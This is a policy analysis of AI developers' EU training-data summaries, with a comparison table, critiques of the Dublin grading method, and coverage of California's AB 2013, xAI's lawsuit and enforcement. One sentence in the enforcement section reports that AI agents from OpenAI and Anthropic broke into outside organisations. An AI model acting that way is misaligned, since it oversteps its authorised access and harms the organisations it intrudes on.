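These bands are too wide to be very useful. C4 and Olmo 3's pretraining text would both fall in the middle band, although Olmo 3's text is about 38 times larger than C4. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, points out that the top band for text contains both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters.

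The second part covers the six kinds of source, and the Commission wants more detail about some than others:

- **Public datasets.** Developers name and link to each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of their public data of that type.
- **Licensed data.** They say only whether they have any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video.
- **Other private data.** They name a dataset only if its use is already publicly known, and otherwise describe it in general terms.
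- **Own crawls.** They give each crawler's name, purpose, behaviour and dates. They also list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by how much content came from each. Small companies list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- **User data.** They say whether they trained on conversations with the model or on data from their other services, and describe those services.
- **Synthetic data.** They name the AI models that wrote it, if those models are on the market.

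A developer that crawled as many domains as Common Crawl did in August 2026 would have to list about 3.3 million. But Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that took all its web pages from it could name the archive and list no domains.

In the last part, developers describe how they respect opt-outs and remove illegal content. They also state whether they have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that includes respecting opt-outs.

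The form has no question about filters for text that is hateful or sexual but legal, so a developer could complete every field properly without revealing whether it had used Google's C4 word list. Developers do not have to give a filter's threshold, the amount of text it removed or its effect on different groups. They can mention commissioned labellers under "other" sources, but do not have to give the labellers' number, location or pay.

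### Seven summaries compared

The table compares what seven developers disclose. DeepSeek's row comes from its V4 model card, which does not follow the EU form.

| Model | Text tokens | Public datasets named | Licensed data | Crawler | User data | Source of synthetic data | Signed the Code's copyright commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Over 10 trillion | Common Crawl | "Other" | GPTBot, 2013 to 2026 | Yes, including ChatGPT | GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and unnamed models | Yes |
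| Claude Opus 5 | Over 10 trillion | Common Crawl | Yes | ClaudeBot, 2024 to 2026 | Yes | Unnamed models | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 (July version) | Over 10 trillion | None | Yes | xAI Web Crawler, 2024 to 2026 | Yes | "Grok" and unnamed models | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Over 10 trillion | None | No description | Link to a list | Yes, including Gemini chats | Gemini 3 family, and possibly unnamed models | Yes |
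| Muse Spark | Over 10 trillion | None | Yes | Link to a list | Yes, including Facebook and Instagram | Unnamed models | No |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Not given | None | Yes | Not given | A small amount | Not given | Not given |
| Apertus 1.5 | 17 trillion | 18, with links | No | "Yes", with no details | No | "Yes", with no details | No |

Suppose the owner of the health site wants to know whether a developer trained on the wart page. For Apertus, the owner can download the named datasets and search them for the page. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, the owner can check whether Common Crawl copied the page, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't say which monthly archives they used. For Grok 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark, the owner has no dataset name to start from.

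None of the five large American developers lists the domains it crawled. They describe types of site instead, such as legal and government resources, or link to a page about their crawlers. The Commission's instructions for this field require the names of the top 10% of domains, although it invites a "summarised narrative".

### Answers that are hard to interpret

Some of the answers are confusing. OpenAI answers no to the question about training on interactions with GPT-6 Astra, but yes to the one about its other services, and gives ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex as examples. The "no" may be true, since the public could only chat with earlier models before GPT-6 Astra was released. But a reader who saw only that answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on chats. Anthropic and xAI answer yes to both questions.

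OpenAI also says its crawling began around March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. GPTBot, the only crawler it names, dates from 2023. The oldest pages must have come from somebody else's crawl, unless the dates refer to when the pages first appeared online. Sites couldn't have opted out in 2013 by blocking GPTBot. OpenAI says it applies blocks on GPTBot to public web datasets where it can find them. This might remove older copies, as Apertus's filter does, but OpenAI doesn't say how far back it applies the blocks.

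For licensed data, OpenAI ticked neither yes nor no, and added its own box marked "Other". It says its partnerships "may include" the right to show a publisher's content to users, access to private archives, or both. A journalist whose newspaper has a deal with OpenAI can't tell from this whether the company trained on their articles.

xAI's answers resemble OpenAI's. Both companies describe their data as having "strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages". In its form for GPT-5.5, which came out before xAI's, OpenAI says its data aims for broad "topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage", and xAI says nearly the same of Grok's. A description that fits two companies' data equally well reveals little about either.

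Meta answers no to the question about "other" sources, where commissioned human-labelled data belongs. But elsewhere on the form, it says outside vendors and its own staff "curated and enriched" the data. Perhaps Meta doesn't count that work as a source.

Google uses one form for a family of models, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The form is dated 2 July 2026, although Gemini 3 Pro went on sale in Europe in November 2025. Google gives the model's knowledge cut-off, January 2025, as its crawling period, but that is at best an end date. Maynard counts only three of the six source questions as answered, but Google's written descriptions imply a yes to five of them. Google also comes closest of the large companies to describing a toxicity filter. It says its processing "may" remove pornographic and violent content, but doesn't say that it removed any.

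The Swiss National AI Institute names far more datasets than any other developer in the table, but its form for Apertus 1.5 has two gaps. The institute ticked yes for using crawlers but gave no name, dates or sites, and it ticked yes for synthetic data without naming a model. In its answer about crawlers, it may have been thinking of the crawls behind its public datasets, which the Commission wants developers to report elsewhere.

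### How researchers in Dublin grade the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin searches for these forms and grades them. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe the method. They split the form into 242 questions, such as whether the developer names its crawler and whether a non-expert could understand the description of it. Each answer earns 1 for sufficient, 0.5 for partly sufficient or 0 for insufficient. AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* gives the weights, which run from 1 for minor details such as the date format to 25 for the list of crawled domains. Then

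score = sum of (weight × mark) ÷ sum of weights

counting only the questions that apply. The lab calculates one score for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it). A score of 90% earns an A, 80% a B+, 60% a C+ and 50% a C. A C sounds like a pass, but the lab's definition of it begins "not transparent and useful".

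Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized OpenAI and Google for releasing new models after the rule took effect with only very brief descriptions of their data. The number of summaries has grown quickly. Blankvoort and colleagues found four in January 2026, all from small or open projects, plus a similar document from Microsoft. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39. In early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and another 46 models that the lab thought should have a summary but apparently did not.

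The models missing a summary include Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The lab calls this list preliminary, and another model's summary might cover some of them. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra summary also applies to all later releases "in the model lifecycle". The Commission allows models to share a summary only if the contents would be identical, so that claim will become harder to defend as OpenAI adds new data.

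| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1 | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The best grades, A+ for both, went to small models from the French company Pleias. Most large developers received C or C+ for transparency.

In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that it could find only one Chinese developer's summary, from MiniMax. By December the lab had also graded summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. Moonshot and Alibaba were on neither its list of summaries nor its list of missing ones. As Maynard notes about Moonshot, a company has to file only if it has put its model on the EU market.

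### What the grades measure

The grades rate how clearly a developer's document describes its training data. A developer that trained on pirated books and described them clearly could therefore get a higher grade than one that used only text it had paid for but filled in the form vaguely.

The lab also assumes that answers are accurate unless the document contradicts itself. The effect of this is easy to see in the user data section of AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which scored 45.5% for transparency. The published weights and part-scores imply this breakdown:

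| What the lab checked | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic answered both yes-or-no questions and gave the type of data | 11 | 11 |
| Those three answers are accurate | 11 | 11 |
| The section is consistent with the rest | 3 | 3 |
| The description lists every service involved | 15 | 0 |
| The description contains nothing else | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 55 | 25 |

Anthropic earned 11 of its 25 points for accuracy that nobody outside the company had checked. Without the accuracy row, its score would be 14 out of 44, or 32%.

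The same summary scored 90% for transparency in the section on opt-outs and illegal content, even though Anthropic describes how it removes illegal content in a single sentence with no detail. That is enough for most of the points because the lab checks whether the developer describes its measures in terms people can understand, not whether an outsider could work out what the filter removed.

A developer can also gain from answering no. For example, if it says it has no synthetic data, it can't lose points on the follow-up questions because they don't apply. This is fair when the answer is true. Bria, an image company that says it trains only on licensed pictures, has little else to disclose and gets grades of B+ and A+.

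According to Maynard, the institute answered no to the questions about crawling and synthetic data in its summary for version 1 of Apertus. Blankvoort and colleagues gave the summary's section on synthetic and other data 100% for transparency. But the team had fine-tuned Apertus using answers from Llama and Qwen models, and the Commission's definition of synthetic data includes other models' output used for alignment, so the answer about synthetic data looks wrong. For version 1.5, the institute changed both answers to yes without adding details, and its transparency grade fell from A to B+. The lack of detail in those answers probably contributed to the drop, in which case the lab marked Apertus down for a more accurate answer about synthetic data.

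The margin of error is also unknown. One researcher scored the first five documents, a second checked the scores with the first researcher, and they recorded no disagreements. Two people scoring separately would better show how much the grades depend on the grader. The difference between OpenAI's C+ and Anthropic's C may mean very little, but the gap between either and Apertus is too large to be the result of inconsistent scoring.

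### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop any generative AI system that Californians can use and that the developer has released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. The law lists 12 items to include in the summary. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, and military systems available only to the federal government.

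| | EU form | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of large public datasets, crawlers and top domains | "Sources or owners" of the datasets |
| Size | Three bands | Number of data points, which can be a range |
| Copyright | How the developer respects opt-outs | Whether the data includes protected material |
| Personal information | Which services supplied user data | Whether the data includes any |
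| Filtering | Measures against illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why |
| Dates | Period of crawling and latest data | Period of collection and first use in development |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None of its own |

AB 2013 goes further than the EU form on filtering, because a developer has to state the purpose of any cleaning, whether or not the text was illegal. But a statement like "we removed harmful content to improve safety" would probably be enough. The copyright question is of limited use because almost any collection of web pages contains copyrighted text, so nearly every developer has to answer yes. It mainly identifies the rare datasets that are entirely in the public domain.

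OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first to post statements. Both described broad categories, such as public web pages, third-party data and material from users, without listing the websites they had copied. The California law has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices.

xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, days before it took effect. It made three arguments under the US Constitution:

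- Its choice of datasets is a trade secret, and forcing it to publish that information takes its property without compensation.
- The law violates free speech by compelling the company to speak.
- The law is too vague, because it doesn't explain how much detail a "high-level summary" needs.

In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Bernal accepted that information about datasets could in principle be a trade secret. But xAI had argued in general terms and had not shown that its datasets, or its ways of cleaning them, differed from its competitors'. xAI's free-speech and vagueness arguments also did not persuade Bernal at that stage. The decision concerned a temporary order, so xAI could still win with better evidence.

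Four months later xAI published its EU summary for Grok 4.5, which covers much of the information that AB 2013 requires. This weakens the claim that *any* summary would reveal secrets. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a detailed summary would, because xAI's first EU summary named no datasets or websites.

### Stanford's transparency index

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 questions. It is voluntary and covers much more than training data, including some things that neither law requires companies to disclose, such as what labellers earn. In December 2025 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 the year before.

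A company must disclose specific information to earn a point. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google earned one for crawling because it names its crawlers and explains how publishers can use the Google-Extended setting to keep their pages out of Gemini's training. DeepSeek had described its use of public and licensed data, but Stanford CRFM gave it no point for how it acquires data. The scores are a year old and predate most of the EU summaries. xAI has named its crawler since it was scored.

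In the index's reports, each question is followed by an example of an answer that would earn the point, and then by what the company has actually disclosed. The examples are easy to mistake for the company's own statements. The reports on both Google and DeepSeek include the example "We acquire publicly available data from only two sources: The Pile and CommonCrawl," which neither company said. Attributing it to Google would be a serious accusation, because the Pile originally contained Books3, the same pirated collection that Anthropic downloaded.

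### Trade secrets and rightsholders

The European Commission says it designed its form to balance developers' secrets against the interests of authors, publishers and other rightsholders. Developers don't have to disclose individual works or the proportions of their sources. Before the form existed, Open Future (2024), a European think tank, argued that trade secrets should not be a blanket excuse for withholding information that people have legitimate reasons to know. According to Maynard, 38 groups representing creators and rightsholders later objected that the EU's measures do not give them enough information to enforce their rights.

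Developers can most easily justify keeping their data mixture and filters secret, because a competitor could save a lot of money by copying a recipe like Olmo 3's. The Allen Institute and the Swiss universities publish their recipes, but they don't depend on selling access to better models than their rivals have.

The trade secret argument is much weaker for the names of crawled websites. Every developer already knows the large sites, and a list without proportions reveals little about how a developer combines its sources. Site owners can often see a crawler's visits in their server records. Developers also have reason to withhold the list, because it would help people sue them. Reddit's case against Anthropic and the $1.5 billion settlement over books show that this risk is real, but it does not make the list a trade secret.

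Even a complete list of domains would help some rightsholders more than others. The health site's owner would learn that a developer had used text from the site, but not whether that text included the wart page. A photographer or songwriter whose work appears on thousands of other people's sites would learn almost nothing.

For sites that aren't on the published list, the Commission suggests that a rightsholder could ask about a particular domain and the developer would say whether it had trained on protected work from there. Rightsholders would learn what matters to them, and developers wouldn't have to publish their full lists. This is voluntary, and none of the five large American developers mentions such a service on its form.

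### Enforcement so far

Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) explains that the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrections. It can also impose fines and have a model taken off the market. Anyone can file a complaint, and whistleblowers have a confidential channel, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. An author who finds a summary inadequate can therefore complain. But the Commission says the AI Office will not check whether a developer used particular works, so the author would still need to go to court or negotiate over a book or photograph.

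The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests the Commission has discussed publicly were not about training data. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that they followed incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents broke into outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

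The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, says the AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied with the summary requirement. No fine or order over a summary is public. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism within Europe that the Commission is enforcing the law too slowly and with too few resources.

The missing lists of crawled domains would be a straightforward place for the AI Office to start. It could identify the omissions from the completed forms, without inspecting any training data, because the form specifies the list.
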